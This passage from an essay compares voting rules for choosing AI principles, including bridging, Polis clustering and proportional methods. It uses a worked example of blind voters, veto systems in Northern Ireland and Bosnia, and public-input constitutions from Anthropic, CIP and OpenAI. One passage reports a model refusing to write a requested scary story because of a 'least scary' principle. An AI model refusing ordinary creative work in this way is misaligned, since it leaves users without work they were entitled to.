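K-means then puts everyone on the map in some cluster, however poorly they fit. Grossi points out that because it minimizes the total squared distance between people and their cluster centres, it can leave some people far from their own centre. Grossi suggests looking at "fair clustering" algorithms, which have other objectives, such as representing people better. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) also criticizes k-means for producing uneven groups or excluding outliers. For organizing discussions, the paper instead proposes cutting the map into equal-sized groups, like slices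 of pizza.

Polis usually finds only two groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had two groups, 20 had three, six had four and three had five. Polis always divides voters into at least two groups, so it can't report that a conversation has none.

The number of groups also depends on the order in which votes arrive, because each calculation starts from the result of the last one. When Gelauff clustered the final votes from scratch, the number matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more accurate, but a minority that gets its own cluster under one calculation may not get one under the other.

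### The argument that dispersed minorities go unprotected

The worry about dispersed minorities can be set out in five steps:

1. A bridging rule scores a statement only by its approval rate in each cluster.
2. A cluster consists of people who vote alike on most statements.
3. Members of a dispersed minority vote like different larger groups on most statements, so they end up in different clusters.
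4. If they are a small part of every cluster, their votes barely lower any cluster's approval rate.
5. A statement that all of them reject can therefore get a high score.

The conclusion follows, but step 2 describes how clusters work on Polis, and not every platform works that way. On Remesh, organizers can make any set of people a group if they know who those people are.

The conclusion also applies to fairly large minorities. Under the minimum rule with a cut-off of 0.5, 16 members of group B can block a statement that everyone else approves. A minority spread evenly across A and B would need more than half of all voters to block the statement, the same as under majority rule.

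### Ten people with one concern

Suppose ten of the 100 voters in the shared example are blind and use screen readers, software that reads text aloud. Seven belong to A and three to B, which is 10% of each group. They vote like the rest of their group on the A-statements and B-statements. Six of them approve the compromise, four from A and two from B, the same approval rates as in each group as a whole.

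Two new statements bring the total to 23. The charts statement says that the model should use charts and pictures instead of text wherever it can. The ten reject it, and the other 90 voters approve it. The screen-reader statement says that every answer should work with a screen reader, even if this means leaving out charts. Only the ten approve it.

| Statement | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Total | Product | Minimum |
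|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 63 (90%) | 27 (90%) | 90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Each A-statement | 70 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 40 (57%) | 20 (67%) | 60 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Each B-statement | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen-reader | 7 (10%) | 3 (10%) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The charts statement comes first under approval voting, both bridging rules and the proportional rules for approval ballots. It adds the most points under proportional approval voting, and it costs the least per supporter under equal shares, at 11 cents.

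If the ten were a third group, the approval rates for the charts statement would be 100% in the rest of A, 100% in the rest of B and 0% among the ten. The product and the minimum of these rates would both fall to zero, although nobody's vote would have changed. With any cut-off, the ten would have a veto.

Without a cut-off, even a group of their own might not be enough to keep the charts statement off a list of ten. Polis's smoothing would raise the statement's product from zero to about 0.08, well below the compromise's 0.22 but above all the others, so it would rank second.

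Polis would be very unlikely to put the ten blind members in one cluster. A blind member of A disagrees with sighted members of A only about the two new statements and perhaps the compromise, but disagrees with blind members of B about all 20 A-statements and B-statements.

The map wouldn't show the ten blind voters as a separate group. If everyone votes on every statement, the division between A and B accounts for 91% of the variation and takes up the horizontal axis. The compromise accounts for about 5% and takes up the vertical axis. The two new statements account for the remaining 4%, but the map has no third axis to show it. Each blind voter lands on the same spot as sighted voters from the same group who voted the same way on the compromise, so even a fairer way of clustering the points couldn't separate them. Grossi also raises the problem of finding a fairer way to draw the map.

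If one more statement about screen readers divided voters in the same way, the vertical axis would show that division instead of the one over the compromise. The seven blind members of A might then form a cluster, but it would probably not include the three blind members of B, who would still be much closer to the rest of B.

### How much the ten have lost

A defender of bridging could reply that the ten do quite well overall. Approval voting would select the charts statement and nine A-statements. The seven in A approve nine of these ten, far more than anyone in B does, and lose on only one issue.

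This reply is good if the charts statement is a minor annoyance to the ten. It is much weaker if the statement would make the model useless to them, since nine principles they like would not make up for that. Approval votes look the same in both cases. The reply also does not apply to the three in B, who approve none of the statements on the list.

### Why justified representation does not help

Justified representation doesn't depend on clusters, so it might help a minority that doesn't form one. The group of ten is just large enough to have a claim to representation, and all ten approve the screen-reader statement.

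But the ten lose this claim as soon as one of them approves anything on the list, and the seven in A approve every A-statement. A list with a single A-statement therefore meets the requirement for the ten, even if it also contains the charts statement and leaves out the screen-reader statement. If the ten had approved only the screen-reader statement, the list would have had to include it.

Selecting statements to cover as many voters as possible leads to the same result. Grossi describes a measure of diversity that counts the voters who approve at least one selected statement. One A-statement and one B-statement already cover all 100 voters, so adding the screen-reader statement doesn't improve the score.

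Equal shares doesn't help them either. The ten would need all of their $10 to buy the screen-reader statement, but by the time the rule has bought the charts statement, six A-statements and two B-statements, they have only $2 left. They have spent the rest on statements they share with their larger groups.

The minimum rule gives the screen-reader statement third place because its 10% approval in both groups gives it a score of 10%, while a statement with 100% approval in one group and none in the other scores zero. The list would then include both the screen-reader statement and the charts statement, which contradict each other. A cut-off, or more common ground between A and B, would remove the screen-reader statement first.

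Ranked ballots are more useful to the ten voters. With 23 statements and 100 voters, Aziz, Guo and Lederer's version of the proportional veto lets a coalition keep one statement off a ten-statement list for every 7.1 members. If all ten rank the charts statement last, they can keep it off the list without belonging to a cluster.

### Averaging over many splits

Blair and colleagues object that Polis and Remesh rely on a single division into groups, which can miss important disagreements. They instead propose a method for approval votes that divides people on every statement on the ballot, into those who approve it and those who don't. The method scores a statement separately on each division and averages the results.

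Applying this to the charts statement under the minimum rule gives the following results:

- On each of the 20 splits made by the A-statements and B-statements, it has 90% approval on both sides and scores 0.9.
- On the split made by the compromise, 54 of the 60 approvers and 36 of the 40 others approve the charts statement, so it scores 0.9 again.
- On the split made by the screen-reader statement, none of the ten approve it, so it scores zero.

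The average score over these 22 splits is about 0.86. The ten now affect the score as a group, but they lower it only slightly from 0.90, far too little to block the statement.

When Blair and colleagues introduce the method, they score each statement without the split between people who approve that statement and people who don't, but their formal definition includes this split. Including it would lower the charts statement's score to 0.82 but would not change the ranking here, because every statement scores zero on its own split and so loses the same proportion of its score.

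The researchers favor two kinds of score with this method. One is the family of power means described earlier, which includes the minimum. The other, called pairwise disagreement, is closer to the product rule. For each pair of people who approve a statement, it counts the statements on the ballot that the two disagree about, then adds up these counts. The charts statement does well because it has 1,701 pairs of approvers with one person from A and one from B (63 × 27), while the compromise has only 800 (40 × 20).

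For a single split, the score is

4 × (share of voters who approve the statement on one side) × (share who approve it on the other)

where both shares are out of all voters. Blair and colleagues show that, apart from its scale, this is the only formula that ranks statements like Polis for fixed groups, ignores how the disapproving voters are divided between the groups, and meets a condition on how the score grows with approval.

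The table shows both averages for the extended example, leaving out each statement's own split.

| Statement | Minimum with groups A and B | Minimum averaged over splits | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.654 |
| Compromise | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.303 |
| Screen-reader | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| Each A-statement | 0 | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Each B-statement | 0 | 0.039 | 0.007 |

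Pairwise disagreement gives small minorities less weight than the averaged minimum does. Even a statement that everyone approves scores only 0.36 on a split of 90 against 10 (4 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 1 on an even split. The ten therefore lower a statement's score by less when they reject it.

### More statements, or the worst split

The ten could gain influence by writing more statements that only they approve. They would need 12 such statements in total for the compromise to overtake the charts statement under the averaged minimum, and 17 to bring the charts statement below a cut-off of 0.5. But other people can also write more statements, which would dilute the ten's influence.

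Blair and colleagues expect important disagreements to attract more statements, and moderators to remove off-topic ones. They also suggest giving substantial statements more weight than platitudes. But moderators often remove repetition too. According to Small and colleagues, moderators of the Taiwanese discussion removed some comments that expressed a sentiment already present. Moderation like this might leave the ten with just one split.

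The averaging comes from a condition that Blair and colleagues call election additivity. If two ballots with the same voters are merged, a statement's score on the merged ballot must be the average of its scores on the two, weighted by how many statements each contains. They prove that only scores that average over splits can satisfy this condition and treat voters alike regardless of their names or total number. But additivity also prevents the ten from blocking anything. The charts statement would score zero on a ballot about screen readers, and adding 21 statements on other topics would bring its score back up to 0.86. Someone who thinks that adding unrelated topics shouldn't dilute a serious objection has a reason to reject the condition.

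An alternative is to score a statement by its worst split instead of the average. The charts statement would then score zero, and the compromise would come first with 0.57. But this rule would let any set of objectors block any statement. One person who dislikes the compromise could submit a statement that nobody else approves. That person would be the entire approving side of the new split, and the compromise would have 0% approval on that side. This would take only a moment in Polis because, as Gelauff notes, the platform automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements.

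Requiring each side of a split to contain at least ten people would stop lone objectors but not an organized group of ten. Any ten of the forty people who reject the compromise could meet the minimum by agreeing to approve a statement written for that purpose.

### French elections

Blair and colleagues compared their scores with Polis's rule on approval votes collected during two French presidential elections. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Everyone's votes on every candidate are known, so missing votes can't explain differences between the rules. The averaged score in these tests used the minimum.

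In 2007, the centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval of the top-ranked candidates, at 47%, and came first under both averaged scores, but Polis's rule ranked him 11th out of 12. The winner under that rule had 43% approval and less varied supporters, so Bayrou did better on both qualities that a bridging rule is supposed to reward.

In 2002, Polis's rule and the averaged minimum chose Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval. Pairwise disagreement chose Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval but less varied supporters. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because no other candidate had both more approval and more varied support.

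The 2007 result shows that a single clustering can give a widely supported option a very low score. It is less informative about dispersed minorities, because Bayrou's supporters made up almost half of the voters. It also concerns the low score of an option that many people like, whereas the ten need protection from an option that most people like.

In real Polis data, comment scores also depend on how participants are clustered. The researchers recalculated the scores of 371 comments from a Polis conversation. When they used Polis's own clusters, their scores matched the official ones almost exactly. When they reclustered the participants with a similar method, the ranking of comments stayed broadly similar, but the score of at least one comment changed by 0.565.

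### What missing votes do

Participants in online discussions cast a much smaller share of the possible votes than voters did in these election data. In a collection of Polis conversations that Blair and colleagues cite, the median conversation has only 15.5% of the possible votes. To test how missing votes affect the rules, the researchers deleted votes from the French data, keeping between 5% and 95% of them, and repeated each test 20 times. They then compared each rule's new ranking with its ranking from the full data.

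When the researchers deleted votes at random, the rankings from both averaged scores stayed fairly stable, but Polis's rule became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half of the votes remained. The gap was larger when they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people. With very few votes, Polis's ranking was negatively correlated with its ranking from the full data, so it tended to reverse the order of the candidates. On three smaller sets of votes, with 60 to 82 voters each, Polis's rule came closer to the other two.

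These tests measure whether a ranking holds up when votes are missing, not whether it is fair. Averaging over splits also needs many votes to detect a small minority, because measuring what supporters of the screen-reader statement think of the charts statement requires people who have voted on both. If each person votes on 15.5% of statements at random, only about 2.4% of people vote on both statements in any given pair. A minority would need over 400 members for ten of them to have voted on both.

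The paper's mathematical guarantee has the same weakness. If a split's smaller side makes up less of the population than the share of votes cast, halving that side multiplies the number of participants required by eight. Blair and colleagues treat this as a worst case and found that the scores work well in practice, but they tested whole rankings and winners, not small groups of objectors.

Polis's method of choosing statements makes things harder for the ten. Gelauff derives from the source code that Polis favors statements with a high approval rate when deciding what to show next. Suppose the charts statement has nine agree votes and one disagree vote, and the screen-reader statement has the reverse. If the two are otherwise alike, Polis is 25 times as likely to show the charts statement to the next participant. Passing on a statement also makes Polis show it less, and people may well pass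 on a statement about software they don't use. (A bug switched these preferences off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

### Which sets of people should count as groups

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people out of 100. If all of these sets counted as groups, any ten people who rejected a statement would be a group with 0% approval. Under the minimum rule with a cut-off of 0.5, six objectors could block a statement, because a group made up of them and any four other people would have at most 40% approval. The bridging rule would then require at least 95% approval overall, regardless of who usually disagrees with whom.

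A bridging rule therefore has to ignore most sets of people, and its designer needs a reason for choosing the ones that count. Polis counts sets of people who vote alike on most statements. These people are likely to lose together repeatedly, as B does, so the persistent-minority objection gives them a strong claim to protection. But this criterion doesn't take into account how badly a single decision could hurt someone.

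Sharing a view on one statement is a much weaker reason, since almost any set of people has something in common. Blair and colleagues can count so many groups only because averaging gives each so little power. They started from the veto principle for approval ballots, which gives more power to people who approve more options. They decided against using it for online discussion because a ballot could contain every statement along with its opposite. Consistent voters would then all approve exactly half of the ballot, so nobody would count as more flexible than anyone else.

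Organizers can also decide in advance that certain people should count as a group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that a group could be defined by responses to hand-picked comments instead of by an algorithm. Polis conversations can include statements about the participants themselves, such as whether they own a cat. A statement such as "I use a screen reader" would identify the ten. But Gelauff found that Polis ignores these statements when clustering participants, so the organizers would have to calculate the group's approval rates themselves.

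This is probably the best protection for the ten under a bridging rule, because it can take into account how a principle would affect them. Blind people have a greater stake in the charts statement than ten people who merely dislike charts. The drawback is that the organizers decide who has a veto. They must know about the minority beforehand, and they will face requests from others who want the same treatment.

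A group defined this way doesn't need a full veto. Konya and colleagues describe a score with two settings, one for how much the least satisfied groups count and one for how much a group's size matters. A designer could use it to give the ten more influence than 10 votes out of 100 without letting them block everything, but would have to decide how much influence is enough.

### "Others" in Northern Ireland

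Some political systems give vetoes to groups that the law names. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Some key decisions need cross-community support, and 30 members can demand it for other matters by signing a petition of concern. Emerson (2023), in *Stormont’s voting system is almost certainly unlawful*, a newspaper column, describes two ways for such a vote to pass:

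- A majority of the whole Assembly, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists.
- At least 60% of the whole Assembly, including at least 40% of both unionists and nationalists.

This works much like the minimum rule with a cut-off, except that members choose their own groups and there is also an overall threshold. In an assembly of 36 unionists, 36 nationalists and 18 others, all of whom vote, 22 unionists can block a proposal that the other 68 members support, but the 18 others cannot block one that every unionist and nationalist supports.

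The votes of others count towards the overall total, so Emerson's conclusion that others "effectively do not count" is slightly too strong. If 19 unionists and 19 nationalists supported a proposal, it would have a majority in both groups but only 38 of the 90 votes, and the others could decide the outcome. They can help to pass a proposal or defeat one that has limited support, but they have no veto of their own.

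The Alliance Party, whose members designate as other, argues in *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong* that the system disenfranchises a growing number of people who are neither unionist nor nationalist. The party wants a weighted majority without designations. Such a rule would count every member's vote equally, but it would remove the guarantee that neither community can be outvoted. With a threshold of 60%, the 18 members designated as other still couldn't block anything alone.

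In a submission to the Assembly, the political scientist McCulloch (2021) writes that designations help to accommodate communities in a deeply divided society but may also entrench the division, and that they often seem unfair to members whose votes count for less. They are also likely to be hard to change. In December 2025, a motion for institutional reform failed to win cross-community support because every unionist who voted opposed it, agendaNi reported.

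### "Others" in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia's constitution, part of the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, recognizes three "constituent peoples" (Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs) and bars everyone else from certain offices. These "others" are members of ethnic minorities and people who don't identify with any particular group, for example because their parents come from different ones.

The upper chamber of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each constituent people. A majority of any people's delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of that people. The proposal then needs a majority of the voting delegates from each of the three peoples, so three delegates out of 15 can be enough to block it. The presidency has one member from each people, and people who belong to none of the three cannot stand for either body.

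Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this exclusion. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) that it violated their rights. The judgment records that the international mediators at Dayton knew the arrangement probably conflicted with human rights, but reluctantly accepted it because some of the parties to the war insisted on it. Peace may have depended on giving each side an equal veto, but this left out people who had not formed a side in the war.

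Bosnians decide their own ethnic affiliation, with no test of language or religion, so in principle an "other" could become eligible by declaring a different identity. The ten blind voters don't have this option in Polis, because the algorithm assigns people to clusters. Bosnia's constitution names its groups, so the exclusion is obvious, and Sejdić and Finci could challenge it in court. But the ten voters might never learn that the clustering had hidden them, since each appears to have a group.

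A later case is closer to the ten people's situation because it involved a concern that cut across the official groups, as theirs cuts across A and B. Slaven Kovačević complained that the rules prevented him from voting for the candidates who best matched his political views, regardless of their ethnicity. A chamber of the Court ruled in his favor in 2023, but the Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible in June 2025, as the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2025) explains.

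## Bridging in practice, in public constitutions for AI models

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, used Polis's product rule to write a constitution. They invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and trained a model on the winning statements.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

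The participants cast 38,252 votes. (Anthropic gives an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing by the 1,002 participants gives 38.) They had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements to start the process, and participants contributed 1,127 in total. Anthropic describes how these became a constitution:

1. CIP's moderators removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
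2. Polis's clustering method divided the participants into two opinion groups. The published chart shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other. These add up to more than 1,002, apparently because the chart includes people whom the researchers later excluded.
3. The researchers ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' estimated approval rates.
4. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and went down the ranking until they had 95 as well. This put the threshold at 0.723.
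5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result was 75 principles.

Anthropic chose the threshold to produce a list about as long as one that had already worked in training, rather than from a view about how much agreement a principle needs. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements passed, and a slightly lower threshold would have included many more.

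Moderation removed 852 statements, about three quarters of the total, before the ranking began. Merging similar statements also changed the balance of the list, for example by reducing ten statements about objectivity to four. Anthropic is unsure whether merging was right, since keeping the duplicates would have preserved majority opinions better. But merging stops a majority from filling the list with repeated versions of the same opinion.

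### Which statements the researchers dropped

Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them. These included "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and a statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others, such as the pair about the common good and individual liberty, failed because the groups disagreed.

The researchers had marked eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, including statements on free speech, historical injustice, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. Comparing the seeds with the final list suggests that only one of these eight, a statement against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart there, while at least nine of the other 13 do.

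Many of the winning statements are very general. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the most "worthwhile" one and the most "acceptable" one. Probably no group would vote against these instructions, and a model would probably learn little from them.

Even a general principle can have consequences voters didn't foresee. One principle in the public constitution was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. People who voted for a less scary AI may not have meant to ban horror stories. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have shown participants examples of model behavior before they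 voted.

### What other rules would have chosen

Anthropic did not report what other voting rules would have selected, so the estimates below are inferences from the threshold and the group sizes. They treat the groups as 65% and 35% of the voters and ignore smoothing and missing votes.

If both groups approved a statement at the same rate, it needed just over 85% approval in each to reach 0.723. If everyone in one group approved it, about 72% of the other group still had to approve it. Every statement that passed therefore had at least 82% approval overall, and every statement with more than about 90% approval passed.

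An approval-voting list with the same number of ideas would have had its cut-off somewhere between those two figures. The two rules could disagree only about statements in this range, such as these invented ones:

| Statement | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Overall approval | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 |
| Second | 78% | 95% | 84% | 0.74 |

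Approval voting ranks the first statement higher, while the product rule keeps only the second. So approval voting could have added statements that much of the smaller group didn't approve. But it would not have added statements that the smaller group rejected outright, because support from the larger group alone comes to only 65%.

The result differs from the shared example because Anthropic's experiment had plenty of statements that nearly all participants liked, while the example had only a single compromise.

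A proportional rule would probably have chosen much the same list too. The smaller group's share of the 75 places would be 26. Each statement that passed had at least 72% approval in that group, so if the merged principles kept the support of the original statements, the group's average member approved at least 54 of the 75 principles. That would satisfy extended justified representation for the group as a whole. Proportional approval voting would also favor another consensus statement over one that only the smaller group liked, because people in both groups would already approve dozens of the chosen principles.

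The statements most likely to benefit from a proportional rule are those that only one group supported, perhaps including those on liberty, the common good and marginalized communities. To get them onto the list, the organizers would probably have needed a separate ballot on disputed questions. With ten places to fill, the larger group might have received six or seven and the smaller group three or four. Some of the chosen statements would have contradicted each other.

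The averages could also hide a minority with a strong claim to some of the places. As many as 106 members of the smaller group could have rejected every winning statement without bringing the group's approval rate below the threshold. If they agreed on enough other statements, they would deserve about seven of the 75 places. Such a minority is unlikely with principles this general, but only the individual votes could rule it out. Anthropic published those votes, though the average participant voted on at most about 14% of the 275 statements.

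### What two groups can hide

The threshold gave both groups a veto. If everyone on the chart had voted on a statement, these numbers of people could have blocked it by withholding approval:

| Where the people withholding approval are | Number needed |
|---|---|
| All in the smaller group | 107 |
| Spread evenly across both groups | 164 |
| All in the larger group | 197 |

A dispersed minority of 5% would fall far short, since a statement that only its members rejected would still score 0.90.

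Most votes are also missing, so the average statement received far fewer than 1,002 votes. If all the votes went to the 275 statements, each received about 139 on average. About 49 of those would have come from the smaller group and seven from a minority of 5%, which is too few to show much about what that minority thinks.

The published analysis does not show which social groups lost. The researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. The survey company's tools also did not let them track race. Most Black participants could have disliked a principle, for example, without anyone noticing.

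Anthropic also excluded people from the vote unless they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. It added this screen after pilots without it produced confused or off-topic statements. It argued that the bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it.

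The process did help one minority that probably didn't form a cluster. Participants wrote three statements about people with disabilities, which became a principle that responses should be "adaptable, accessible, and flexible" for them. Anthropic's own constitution had no specific principle on accessibility. A dispersed minority can therefore do well under a bridging rule if other people support what it wants. The screen-reader users in the earlier example lost because they had no support from anyone else.

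### How the trained model performed

Anthropic trained two small models in the same way except for their constitutions. The public model used the 75 public principles, and the standard model used Anthropic's own 58. They performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them similarly helpful but rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

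The clearest difference between social groups came from BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, including race, religion, age and gender identity. The reduction was especially large for disability and physical appearance, which the principle on accessibility may partly explain.

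A second test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans of different political views. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, by a small but significant margin. The public model was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model. Anthropic thinks this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality, which both opinion groups had supported.

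None of these tests compares voting rules. The standard constitution came from Anthropic's employees, and nobody trained a model on a list of principles chosen by approval voting or a proportional rule. The two opinion groups also didn't rate the finished model, so we don't know whether the smaller group was as satisfied as the larger one. Anthropic had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and left conflicts between them for the model to resolve.

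### Community Models

In *Community Models*, CIP describes how it later turned the method into a tool that any community can use. Members write and vote on principles in Polis, and the tool keeps those with high support in every opinion group, so it handles disagreement within a community as the 2023 experiment did. The model doesn't need to be trained on the resulting constitution. For each question, it drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and revises it.

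Disagreement between communities is easier to handle, because each can have its own model. CIP tried the tool with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and a group for people returning from long prison sentences. The last group wanted a model that would always recommend speaking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer. Former prisoners would be a small minority in a national vote, and other voters might not see why this mattered, but they could decide on this rule within their own community.

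All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members made little use of the chatbots. CIP concluded that people can usually get what they need from an ordinary chatbot by changing their prompts. It now thinks collective rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't control, such as AI tutors in a school district or software that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first. In those settings, a minority can't leave and write its own constitution, so the choice of voting rule matters much more.

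### Principles chosen without a vote

Other researchers select principles by how well they predict people's choices. *C3AI* (2025) started with 495 candidate statements, including some from the 2023 vote, and reduced them to 185 principles. A language model used each principle to choose between pairs of responses, and the researchers checked how often it picked the same response as people had. On average, it did so 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also removed principles that were redundant because they led to similar choices, which left 14.

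This method has no separate step for handling disagreement between people. Each pair of responses has one "chosen" answer, which in the Reddit data was the one with more upvotes. A principle that matched a minority's preference would count as wrong on those pairs.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that selects principles by how well they work together. The principles vote on which response is better, and the method adds new principles if they improve the majority's verdict. This favors principles that disagree with the existing ones in cases where the existing ones are wrong. But on new data, the method did no better than choosing the best principles one by one. Because the voters are principles, a majority vote doesn't show how many people agree.

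*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what people write. Its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, takes half of its principles from the reasons people gave for preferring one response to another, and the other half from a survey asking what principles AI should follow. A language model splits the survey answers into separate principles, and an algorithm groups those with similar meanings.

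For the survey answers, Bell and colleagues use a "proportionally fair" clustering algorithm, meant to keep different groups' values represented. Each cluster should stand for at least three statements. The final step then ranks the clusters by how similar the statements within each one are, and keeps the top five. Bell and colleagues treat this similarity as a rough proxy for consensus, but it measures agreement inside a cluster, not whether anyone outside accepts the principle. An unusual idea that three people phrased in nearly the same way could outrank a popular idea that people expressed in many ways. The final list can therefore fail to represent groups proportionally, even if the clusters did.

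In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the new constitution to one inferred from preferences alone, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But another 50 people, who rated the principles individually, showed no significant preference for either set. People may judge a list differently from its parts, which is a potential problem for every rule that counts votes on separate statements. Bell and colleagues did not compare their constitution with one chosen by vote, and they stress that it is only a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

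### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI collected public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

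OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the document closer to the participants' views. In one approach, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses. In another, a language model proposed changes and kept those that increased agreement with the participants' rankings. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final wording.

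No group had a veto or a guaranteed share of the changes. OpenAI focused on preferences that people shared "across the crowd" and left their disagreements to future research. Choosing changes that raise average agreement is closer to approval voting than to bridging, since a change can please most people while moving the model further from what a minority wants. The internal reviewers could correct this, but only if they noticed it and thought it important.

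OpenAI also suggests that future models could have several defaults reflecting different values, and it already lets users customize their assistants. These options would help people who want different answers for themselves, but not a minority that objects to what the model tells everyone else.
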